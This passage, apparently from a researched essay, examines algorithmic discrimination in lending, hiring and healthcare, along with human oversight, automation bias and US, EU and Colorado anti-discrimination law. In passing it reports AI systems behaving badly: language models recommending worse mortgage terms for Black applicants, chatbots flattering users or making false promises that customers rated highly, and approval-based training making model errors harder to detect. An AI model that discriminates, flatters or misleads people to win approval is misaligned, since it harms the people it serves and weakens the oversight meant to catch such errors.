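The evidence on lending is less favourable to algorithms. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) compared the interest rates American borrowers paid on two kinds of mortgage. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies Congress created, guarantee the first kind against default, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures the second. Because the lender passes on most of the risk, it has little reason to charge one borrower more than another who is equally risky under the guarantor's rules.

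Black and Latino borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than equally risky borrowers from other groups, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Bartlett and colleagues estimate that this cost minority borrowers over $450 million a year. Online lenders that rely on algorithms had gaps similar to other lenders' on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but smaller gaps on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

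Algorithmic lenders did better on approvals. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, which summarises a 2019 version of the study, reports that lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6 percent more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. One possible explanation for why software would approve people equally but charge them unequally is that the two decisions serve different aims. A lender wants to approve anyone likely to repay, and to charge as much as each customer will accept. Pricing software can therefore learn to charge more in places where people rarely compare offers, without any data on race.

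In this comparison, borrowers choose their lenders, so people who apply online may differ from those who visit a branch in ways the data do not show. The bail study mostly avoided this problem.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential application data to re-examine mortgage approvals. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt than White applicants, and race-blind underwriting software approved them less often. These and other risk factors in the data explained most of the gap in lenders' denial rates. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of it. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that unequal treatment has recently played a smaller role in denials than earlier studies suggested. If so, replacing loan officers with software can remove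 only a small part of the approval gap, because most of it comes from differences in credit scores and debt, which the software also uses.

These results also may not apply to language models. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment in which the models recommended refusing Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical applicants.

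### Why software may be easier to question than a person

Even when an algorithm is no fairer than a person, its unfairness may be easier to prove. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) start by noting that it is hard to find out why a person made a decision. A manager accused of rejecting a woman because of her sex may lie. Even an honest manager may not know the real reason, because people often decide first and make up their reasons afterward. Asking how the manager would have treated her if she were a man produces only a guess.

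An investigator can test whether an applicant's sex affects a program's result by changing the sex and running the program again. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can predict what a complex algorithm will do by reading its code. They think this matters less than it seems, because an investigator can experiment with the program and test its developers' choices. If none of those choices explains a gap between groups, the gap may come from real disadvantages outside the decision, such as worse schools.

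By the same reasoning, they recommend that some programs know applicants' race, though this is hard to reconcile with discrimination law. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students, a college's program can correct for this only if it can learn that Black students later get better grades than their letters predict.

Kleinberg and colleagues' argument depends on developers keeping the training data and other components, investigators having access to them, and somebody examining them. The researchers warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

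The hospital study met all three conditions, and the researchers traced the bias to a single choice, using costs as the label. Most of the other cases failed at least one condition. Sweden's benefits agency would not release its data, and British police forces did not always record their face searches. In the Workday lawsuit, the data that could settle the question belong to employers who are not defendants. Software can be far easier to examine than a person, but its owner often decides whether anyone may examine it.

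The advantage is clearer for language models that anyone can use. Gao and colleagues could show each model they tested thousands of matched pairs of candidates. A human recruiter would soon notice that the candidates were matched, and would tire long before seeing them all.

### What the doctors changed

Many rules combine people and software by requiring human oversight, meaning that people have the task and the power to check, override or stop a system. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had such an arrangement. It automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the care program. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it gave the patient's doctor information from medical records and insurance claims, and asked the doctor to consider enrolment.

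The program enrolled 1.3 percent of the sample, and 19.2 percent of those enrolled were Black. To see what the doctors had contributed, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated other ways of filling the same number of places. Two of the simulations enrolled the same number of people at each score level as the program had, and changed only which people were chosen.

| How the places were filled | Black patients among those enrolled |
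|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, after doctors' review | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| By predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| By predicted costs alone, ignoring the original score | 17.2% |
| By predicted illness alone, ignoring the original score | 29.2% |

For every 1,000 people enrolled, the doctors' review enrolled about 9 more Black patients than a lottery would have. Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have enrolled 86 more. The difference between the doctors' choices and the lottery was not statistically significant (P = 0.83), so the doctors may have corrected none of the bias.

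The doctors did not fully control enrolment, which also depended on administrative matters such as which practice a patient attended and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. The simulations also could not account for everything a doctor knew. Patients below the 55th percentile never reached the doctors' review, however sick they were. A doctor who looks at one patient at a time is also unlikely to notice that Black patients are sicker than White patients with the same score, which the researchers saw only by comparing thousands of records.

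### Why checking is hard

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as European data protection law does. A government office can escape such a rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Fourteen of the texts emphasise that officials remain free to disagree with the software, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green concludes from earlier experiments and field studies that people cannot reliably perform the role any of these policies gives them.

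One reason is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a reviewer to fail to act because the software raised no alarm, or to follow the software's advice despite evidence against it. Green reports that experts are susceptible too, and that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

Deferring to software can also be sensible. Suppose a lender's software judges 95 percent of applicants correctly, and a loan officer working alone judges 85 percent correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 18.5 percent of applicants. The software is wrong in only 23 percent of those disagreements, so an officer who wants to be right as often as possible should always defer to it.

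Now suppose the software is right about only 80 percent of applicants from one small group. When the officer and the software disagree about someone from that group, the software is wrong 59 percent of the time, so the officer should stick with their own decision. But an officer who knows only the overall accuracy will defer to the software here too, and its mistakes about that group will stand. To do better, the officer needs to know the error rates for each group, which the lender may never have measured.

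Green quotes an old observation that organisations usually adopt software because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than the original job. Showing reviewers the software's reasons does not reliably help, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training language models on people's approval can also make the models' errors harder to spot.

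But reviewers don't always defer. Judges in several American jurisdictions have often overridden a risk program's recommendation to release a defendant. They have also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. The gains in the bail simulation would therefore shrink, and might disappear, if judges could reject the algorithm's advice whenever they disagreed with it.

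Frequent overrides don't prove that a reviewer is checking software carefully, though some guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is really checking. Suppose the lender's software makes 1,000 decisions and 950 are right. A reviewer who overrides 100 of them at random will correct about 5 mistakes and create about 95 new ones, leaving about 860 right.

Green's review contains an exception. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse overrode many of the errors made by a program that scored the families. One plausible reason is that they could weigh the score against the report itself.

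### Two experiments with biased advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight with 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up as many sums as they could in five minutes, or had decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

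About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" program that did not use sex or nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" one that used both. The generic program strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic program as the fair one, so the warning and their own judgment did not prevent discrimination. The fair program reduced bias by sex but not by nationality. Before seeing any applicants, 60 percent of the professionals had said they preferred Germans. Germans favoured Germans and Italians favoured Italians, and they acted on these preferences as much with the software as without it. An unbiased program can't make decisions fair if its user overrides the recommendations to suit a prejudice.

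Incentives may have contributed to this. In the researchers' checks, the generic programs predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 91 to 92 percent compared with 84.5 percent), so a professional who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow the biased advice. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software.

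Overseers can be equally likely to follow either program without following either often. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), an earlier summary of the project, says that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", but the second experiment found almost the opposite.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 Americans screen résumés online for 16 kinds of job. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five male candidates. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so the researchers could discard rounds in which a participant was not paying attention. Anyone who avoided him had to pick either both White candidates and one of the other two, or one White candidate and both of the others.

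Participants first chose without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or extremely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on preferences they measured in real language models, and also used the reverse of those preferences. The table gives the estimated percentage of rounds in which participants picked two White candidates.

| AI recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
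|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 41 |
| Balanced | 49 | 54 |
| White candidates about three-quarters of the time | 75 | 70 |
| Only White candidates | 90 | 85 |
| White candidates about a quarter of the time | 25 | 23 |
| Only non-White candidates | 9 | 14 |

With moderately biased advice, participants reproduced the software's bias almost exactly. They resisted extreme bias only a little. Even those who called the recommendations poor changed their choices. For well-paid jobs, they were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates when the software recommended only non-White ones than with no advice.

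All four serious candidates in the experiment were equally good, so a participant could follow the software's advice to break a tie. The experiment therefore does not show that people will pass over a better candidate because software recommends a worse one. But employers face many near-ties when they make a shortlist, and a program that always breaks them in favour of one group will have a large effect over thousands of applications.

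Adding a person did not remove the software's bias in either experiment, but one group mostly ignored the software while the other copied it. Several differences between the experiments could explain why. The European professionals had stated their preferences in advance, received a warning about the biased program and could compare short lists of traits. The Americans were mostly not professional recruiters, did not know that the study was about bias, and had about a minute for each qualified candidate. Wilson and colleagues chose that limit to resemble real screening, but neither experiment varied the time, so we can't tell from them how much of the effect came from haste.

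### Who takes the blame

Reviewers may be blamed for a system's mistakes even when they can't correct them. After Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit, the three companies behind the face-search system blamed the people who had used it. The city's police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible, because they chose to use software they knew was unreliable on Black faces in a city with a large Black population.

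The officers had made mistakes, and blaming only the leadership would excuse them too easily. But punishing a detective does nothing about the next poor match. Green also shows how the promise of human review can protect the people who chose the system from blame. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it just a "second opinion" when critics attacked it.

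Wisconsin's highest court used a similar argument in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS. The court allowed judges to consider the program's scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence. If scores do change sentences, Green argues, the court should have asked whether the program was good enough instead of relying on judges to compensate for its faults.

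### Which arrangements have evidence behind them?

The most promising way to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the software's advice. Green cites experiments in which this improved the joint decisions. It also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before the software could influence them. But it takes longer, and an employer that bought software to save time may not want its staff to read every file first.

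Reviewers also need information that does not come from the software. The Dutch officials who checked high-scoring benefit applications could not see what had raised the score, but they could ask for documents. In Sweden, an employer's record of when a parent worked would have given an investigator more information than a risk score. This evidence comes from individual cases, not controlled experiments, so it is suggestive at best.

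An organisation can measure its reviewers as well as its software. The lender could put 100 old applications with known mistakes into its officers' ordinary work and count how many mistakes they catch for each group. It could also record every recommendation, override and outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that overrides become visible once an algorithm is part of the process, so these records could show whether the officers corrected mistakes or added prejudice. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends continuous monitoring and giving decision makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Similar measurements revealed the bias of Amsterdam's caseworkers and showed how little the hospital's doctors had changed. The Joint Research Centre's experiment did not test whether people become fairer once they see their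 own figures.

Some popular measures have weaker support. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, some participants first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status, similar to those in workplace bias training. They chose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes more often, by up to 13 percentage points, but none of the separate comparisons was statistically significant. Some agencies require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green lists this among the measures researchers still need to evaluate. If staff must write a justification only when they disagree, agreeing is less work, so the rule could make automation bias worse.

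When a system's design is at fault, the power to stop the system matters more than the power to override a single decision. No doctor could change the label that the hospital software predicted, and correcting for it patient by patient would have required thousands of separate judgments. Changing the label removed most of the bias at once. Amsterdam's alderman and OpenAI's managers had the power to stop a system and used it. New York City's officials also had it, but they left a misleading chatbot online for 22 months.

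Green would have agencies do much of this work before launch. A government agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the explanation. This would be slow, and an agency might struggle to produce evidence about reviewers who have not yet started. Approval can also rest on incomplete facts. Australia's cabinet approved Robodebt based on a proposal that left out the government lawyers' advice. A public review might have exposed the omission, because welfare lawyers outside the government could have objected before the first letters went out.

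## Should the law act on harmful effects where there was no intent?

American constitutional law defines intentional discrimination narrowly. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a state hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men. Lawmakers could easily foresee that the preference would keep women out of many good jobs, but the Court held that foreseeing the harm was not enough. A government discriminates intentionally only if it chooses a policy at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

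A police force that keeps a biased setting to get more leads acts in spite of the bias rather than because of it, and so does a lender that ignores its analyst's memo. By that standard, none of the four degrees of "no malicious intent" counts as intentional discrimination, even when managers knew of the harm and tolerated it, so a law can cover them only if it is based on effects.

### From *Griggs* to the 1991 statute

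The doctrine of disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company, a North Carolina electric utility, used a high school diploma and a general intelligence test to decide who could get its better jobs. In that state, 34 percent of White men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. Employees who had met neither requirement did the work well. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. It held that Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

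The lower courts may have been generous in finding that Duke Power did not intend to discriminate. The company had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced the new test on the day Title VII took effect.

In 1989 the Supreme Court made these cases harder to win. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were not White and most people in other jobs were White. The Court required the workers to identify the specific practice that caused the imbalance and to persuade the judge that the company had no good reason for that practice. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII and reversed the second requirement, but left the first in place.

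A disparate-impact case now has three steps. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets them out before attacking the way federal agencies have applied them. In an invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a call centre, which screens them with a program that marks down applicants for employment gaps of more than six months.

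The rejected women must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The program passes 500 men and 350 women, an impact ratio of 0.70, and with so many applicants, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Their expert reruns the program without the data on employment gaps. It still passes 850 people, of whom 445 are men and 405 are women, a ratio of 0.91.

The call centre must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". It produces records showing that 80 percent of people who score above the pass mark stay at least a year, compared with 60 percent of the lower scorers it hired before it had the program.

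The women can still win if the company refuses to use an equally effective alternative that does less harm. When the algorithm ignores employment gaps, 79 percent of the people it selects stay for a year, compared with 80 percent for the current version. The court has to decide whether the alternative is equally effective despite that difference.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* describes a dispute between Upstart, a company that uses AI to make lending decisions, and its independent monitor. The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants less often and identified versions that would narrow the gap. Upstart declined to adopt them because they predicted defaults less accurately. The monitor considered the loss of accuracy "so small as to not be meaningful" and thought a court would require the change.

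### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European law also covers unintended effects, but it requires more of employers. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an "appropriate and necessary" way to achieve it. Other directives define it in much the same way for sex, age, disability and religion. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it. The French finding against Meta over job advertisements was based on indirect discrimination.

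Keeping staff for a year is a legitimate aim, but in Europe the call centre would have to show that it needed to mark applicants down for employment gaps to achieve it. If an algorithm that ignored the gaps worked almost as well, that would count against the call centre. In the United States, the rejected women would have to find such an algorithm and prove that it works.

The EU's Court of Justice applied the test strictly in *CHEZ*, a 2015 case about a Bulgarian electricity company. In a mainly Roma district, the company had mounted meters six or seven metres above the ground to stop people tampering with them, while its meters elsewhere were below two metres. The Court told the Bulgarian judges to consider whether a less harmful method would have worked and, if not, whether the disadvantage to residents was still out of proportion to the company's aims. A shopkeeper who was not Roma could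 bring the complaint because she, like the residents, could not read her meter.

Intent can still affect the remedy, as it can in the United States. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU, and its employment tribunals must consider a declaration or a recommendation before awarding compensation for unintended indirect discrimination.

### False statements without intent

Branches of law also differ in the state of mind they require for liability over a false statement. Fraud generally requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Negligent misrepresentation, the basis of Jake Moffatt's win against Air Canada, requires only carelessness. Under consumer law, a speaker who was neither dishonest nor careless can often still be liable.

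The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under a policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably, on a point likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

The EU has a similar directive on unfair commercial practices. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised that it alone could offer certain hotels on certain dates. The hotels had promised this in their contracts and then broke the promise. The Court of Justice held that the advertisement could be unlawfully misleading even if the agency had taken all reasonable care.

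Australia's Federal Court applied consumer law to a ranking algorithm in 2020, when it found that the hotel comparison site Trivago had misled consumers. Trivago had presented itself as a way to find a cheap room, but its algorithm gave great weight to how much each booking site would pay for a click. In about two-thirds of listings, the top offer was not the cheapest available. The court imposed a penalty of A$44.7 million in 2022. The invented parcel firm, whose chatbot promised delivery tomorrow because customers rated that answer highly, would probably lose under all three countries' rules.

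These laws deal mainly with purchases, so they fit poorly when a chatbot flatters somebody about a family quarrel, or when a city's free chatbot misstates the law. But they can apply to what companies say about their own tools. In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union complained to the FTC about the consulting firm Aon, which had marketed personality tests for job applicants as "bias free". The complaint alleged that the tests disadvantage autistic people and people with mental health disabilities. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the FTC has since given up disparate-impact cases, saying they exceed its authority. It could still act against a company that falsely claims its tool is fair, without proving discrimination, intended or not.

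### Why liability for effects has supporters

A plaintiff can seldom find intent in a trained system. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, calls the constitutional tests of intent "essentially useless" for such systems because an algorithm has no intent. Its developers may intend the harm, but they can also cause it without intending to.

SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants for landlords, rejected Mary Louis, a Black woman who had paid her rent for 16 years. Louis had a housing voucher, and under such vouchers the authorities pay about 73 percent of the rent directly to the landlord, but SafeRent's program did not take this into account. A tenant earning $1,800 a month would appear unable to afford a $2,000 flat, though her own share of the rent would be only $540. Louis and her fellow plaintiffs argued that the error fell hardest on Black and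 Hispanic applicants, who hold a disproportionate share of vouchers. They did not need to claim that SafeRent wanted to exclude Black tenants. SafeRent settled for almost $2.3 million and agreed to have outside experts validate its future scores, so no court decided whether it had discriminated.

The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, also argues that liability gives companies a reason to test. Developers can usually build several models that are about equally accurate, and some treat groups more equally than others, but a developer who never compares the models won't find out which ones do. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle a case with Massachusetts, which had faulted it both for the alleged disparities and for "failing to test its models for disparate impact."

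Swisher thinks the existing doctrine is too weak for algorithms. If a program combines a hundred inputs, the disparity may not come from any single one, and then the plaintiff cannot identify the practice to blame. The 1991 statute partly addresses this by letting a court treat the whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its parts are inseparable. But the plaintiff still needs access to the program, and getting it is often the harder problem.

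Swisher proposes that lawmakers instead limit the mutual information between a program's decisions and a protected trait, which measures how much one reveals about the other. With equal numbers of men and women, it runs from 0 bits, when a decision reveals nothing about the applicant's sex, to 1 bit, when it reveals it completely. For a pass-or-fail program, it equals the uncertainty of the overall result minus the average uncertainty within each group:

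H(0.425) − ½ [H(0.50) + H(0.35)] ≈ 0.984 − 0.967 = 0.017 bits,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and the numbers are the call centre's pass rates for everyone, for men and for women. The result is tiny. Somebody who guessed that everyone the program passed was a man, and everyone it rejected was a woman, would be right only 57.5 percent of the time. Lawmakers would have to set the limit extremely low to catch a gap that already falls well short of the four-fifths rule.

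### The objection that it makes employers count by race

The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law, argues against the EEOC's version of disparate impact. It says that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some protected group, and that an employer that fears a lawsuit over each difference will protect itself by equalizing outcomes across groups, which requires taking race into account.

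Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and White candidates did better than the others. The city feared a disparate-impact suit over the gap and threw out the results, so candidates who had studied for months lost their chance of promotion. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that throwing out the results was itself intentional discrimination, since the city had no "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a suit.

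The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to the burden on employers. Under federal guidelines from 1978, an employer whose test has an adverse impact must validate it by showing evidence that it relates to the job. Depending on the type of study, the employer must document between 19 and 34 "essential" items. A large company can hire specialists, but a firm with 30 employees might give up a useful test.

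Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a July 2026 response from former leaders of the EEOC. They say the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine pressures employers into racial decisions, and relies heavily on a separate opinion in *Ricci* that only Justice Antonin Scalia signed. The 1991 statute also forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different pass marks, because of race or sex. So the call centre cannot lawfully close its gap by adding points to women's scores, and has to change what the program measures for everyone.

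Even dropping employment gaps from the call centre's software may be suspect. The Office of Legal Counsel considers a race-neutral step intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and its opinion cites a court that extended the reasoning of *Ricci* to sex. On this view, the call centre can drop employment gaps because they add almost nothing to its predictions, but it may have discriminated against men if it drops them because too few women are passing. The argument that it is unfair to judge companies by results would therefore lead to courts investigating why a company changed its software.

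*Ricci* offers a better place to draw the line, between designing a test and cancelling its results. The Court wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. New Haven injured particular people by cancelling results they had already earned. A developer who compares several models on old applications and picks an equally accurate one with a smaller gap takes no earned promotion away from anyone. The racial objection is therefore much weaker against testing before launch than against changing the outcome afterwards. Most of the repairs that worked in the documented cases, such as the hospital software's new label, changed the design.

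Under the statute, a difference in outcomes between groups only opens a disparate impact case, and the employer can still justify it. The complaint that disparate impact treats every difference as a wrong is therefore too broad. Much depends on how strong the justification must be, and the government tried to change that standard.

### What Washington changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability from civil rights enforcement. According to the order, as quoted in a Justice Department summary, the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. About a month later the EEOC dropped its pending disparate-impact cases and stopped funding state agencies' work on such claims, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026).

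The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026, at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional, and that Title VII is constitutional only if disparate impact is a way to expose probable intentional discrimination. The Office therefore interpreted all three steps of the disparate-impact test in the employer's favour.

| Step | What the call centre case would require under the opinion |
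|---|---|
| Cause | The women must prove that the program itself, and no outside factor, caused the gap |
| Justification | The company need only show that marking down employment gaps plausibly serves a valid purpose |
| Alternative | The women must prove that another version works "just as well", at no greater cost |

On these terms the company would almost certainly win. Its records show much more than a plausible purpose, and the difference between 80 and 79 percent would probably be enough to reject the alternative. Most of the developers in the documented cases could also have met the second requirement, since an insurer or hospital could reasonably want to predict medical costs. If the law punishes only effects that suggest hidden intent, it covers almost no unintended discrimination.

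But this office's opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green, which also writes that no court had yet taken up the opinion's new reading. Workers can still sue under Title VII, and judges will decide for themselves what the statute means. The opinion also expressly excludes age discrimination, which has its own statute, so it does not affect the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday*.

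Some states have moved in the opposite direction. New York and New Jersey expanded their own disparate-impact rules in December 2025, while Illinois and Maryland passed bills to write the doctrine into their laws. An employer that recruits nationally may therefore face a state investigation of its screening program in New Jersey but no federal one.

The EEOC has continued to undo its earlier policy. On 28 October it rescinded its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat criminal records. It has also sent the White House a proposal, for review, to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In December the commissioners voted 2–1 to stop requiring companies to report the race and sex of their workers (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*).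 For six decades the agency had used those figures to look for signs of discrimination, including the intentional discrimination it now prioritizes.

The Supreme Court has not yet said whether it accepts the constitutional argument. In January 2026 it declined to review a ruling that upheld a jury's verdict of disparate impact against a mortgage lender, according to Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026). Such a refusal sets no precedent. In October it agreed to hear a case from Montgomery County, Maryland, where parents say the school district designed a race-neutral admissions policy to admit fewer Asian American children. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) says the question is whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intent. The parents want effects to matter less, because Asian American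 children still made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied. A ruling for the parents would not by itself abolish disparate impact in employment law, though the justices' reasoning might influence later cases about it.

### Will companies test less?

Liability encourages a company to test only when it expects ignorance to cost more than testing. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the call centre's program has an unlawful gap, a one in ten chance that somebody would sue over such a gap, and a lawsuit would cost $3 million. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × $3 million, or $60,000, so a $40,000 test is worth buying if the company repairs whatever it finds. If the end of federal enforcement halves the chance of a lawsuit, the expected loss falls to $30,000, which is less than the price of the test.

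A company that would not fix the harms a test found is better off not testing, even for free, because plaintiffs could use the results as evidence. This problem has already arisen in New York City, where some employers covered by the audit law paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

There is little evidence of a change so far. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), labour economists said that fewer new clients had asked for broad audits of pay, promotion and hiring in recent years. They sell such audits, so they would notice a drop, but they gave no figures, and companies also cut audits to save money. One economist had seen more interest in detailed analyses by race, sex and age together, partly because White men were bringing more lawsuits. Lawyers still advise testing. Stefanie Camfield, who advises employers, said that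 courts are unlikely to hear many disputes about today's decisions until after Trump has left office, when a new administration may enforce the old rules.

Congress tried to protect testing in 1996 by letting lenders keep the results of some self-tests from plaintiffs and regulators if they correct the problems they find. But the privilege covers only tests that generate new information, such as sending pairs of actors to ask for a loan. It does not cover a statistical analysis of a lender's existing applications, which is how most developers would look for bias in a scoring program. A wider privilege would remove one reason not to test, but it would also keep the best evidence from people the program had already harmed. It should therefore apply only if the problem is fixed promptly, and plaintiffs should still be able to get the underlying data and run their own analysis.

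### A duty to test or a duty to explain

A legislature can also require testing directly, rather than rely on the fear of lawsuits to prompt it. Colorado did so in 2024 with the first comprehensive state law on AI, which required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Users also had to assess each system's impact every year and tell the state's attorney general if they discovered that it had discriminated.

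The act never took effect. Businesses called it too burdensome, lawmakers postponed it, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. The new law gives people notice, explanations and human review, much of which was also in the old act.

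| | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to look for unequal effects | Yearly impact assessment | None | Developers must check their data for bias |
| Rights after a refusal | Reasons, correction of data, human review where feasible | Reasons within 30 days, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable | Explanation of the system's role, on request |
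| Status in December 2026 | Repealed before it took effect | Due on 1 January 2027, with a lawsuit pending | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

If the call centre rejects a woman in Colorado in 2027, she should learn that it used a program in the decision, and perhaps that her two years at home with a child lowered her score. She could correct a wrong date and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. But she would not learn that the program passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, and the company would not be required to find this out.

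The new law still has some advantages. It covers any program that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, so an employer could not escape it by giving the score slightly less weight, as one can in New York City. Applicants would no longer have to guess from a rejection email sent at two in the morning that software had screened them. The rules on human review are unusually specific. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overturn the decision, and look at the primary evidence rather than simply defer to the program. But a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot notice a difference between groups, just as the hospital's doctors could not.

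Only the attorney general can enforce the 2026 act, and must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation first. People can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws, and the act requires courts to divide liability between the developer and the user according to fault, which may give both a reason to test.

The start date for enforcement is uncertain. In xAI's lawsuit, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce the old act or any replacement until 14 days after the court rules on the company's request for an injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still suspended in early October. Business groups have since asked the attorney general to reconsider the detailed rules and the short time to prepare for them, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

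The EU's AI Act relies much more on work before launch. It classifies some systems as high-risk, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Developers of these systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical records, and design the systems so that people can oversee and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

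These duties would have required someone to ask about many of the harms that nobody had looked for. But the Act sets no maximum gap between groups, and most developers of hiring tools will assess their own compliance. The Act also requires designs that keep overseers aware of automation bias, although experiments suggest that awareness alone does little. A developer could complete the paperwork and still choose a label like the hospital software's if it checked only who was in the data and not what the label meant for each group.

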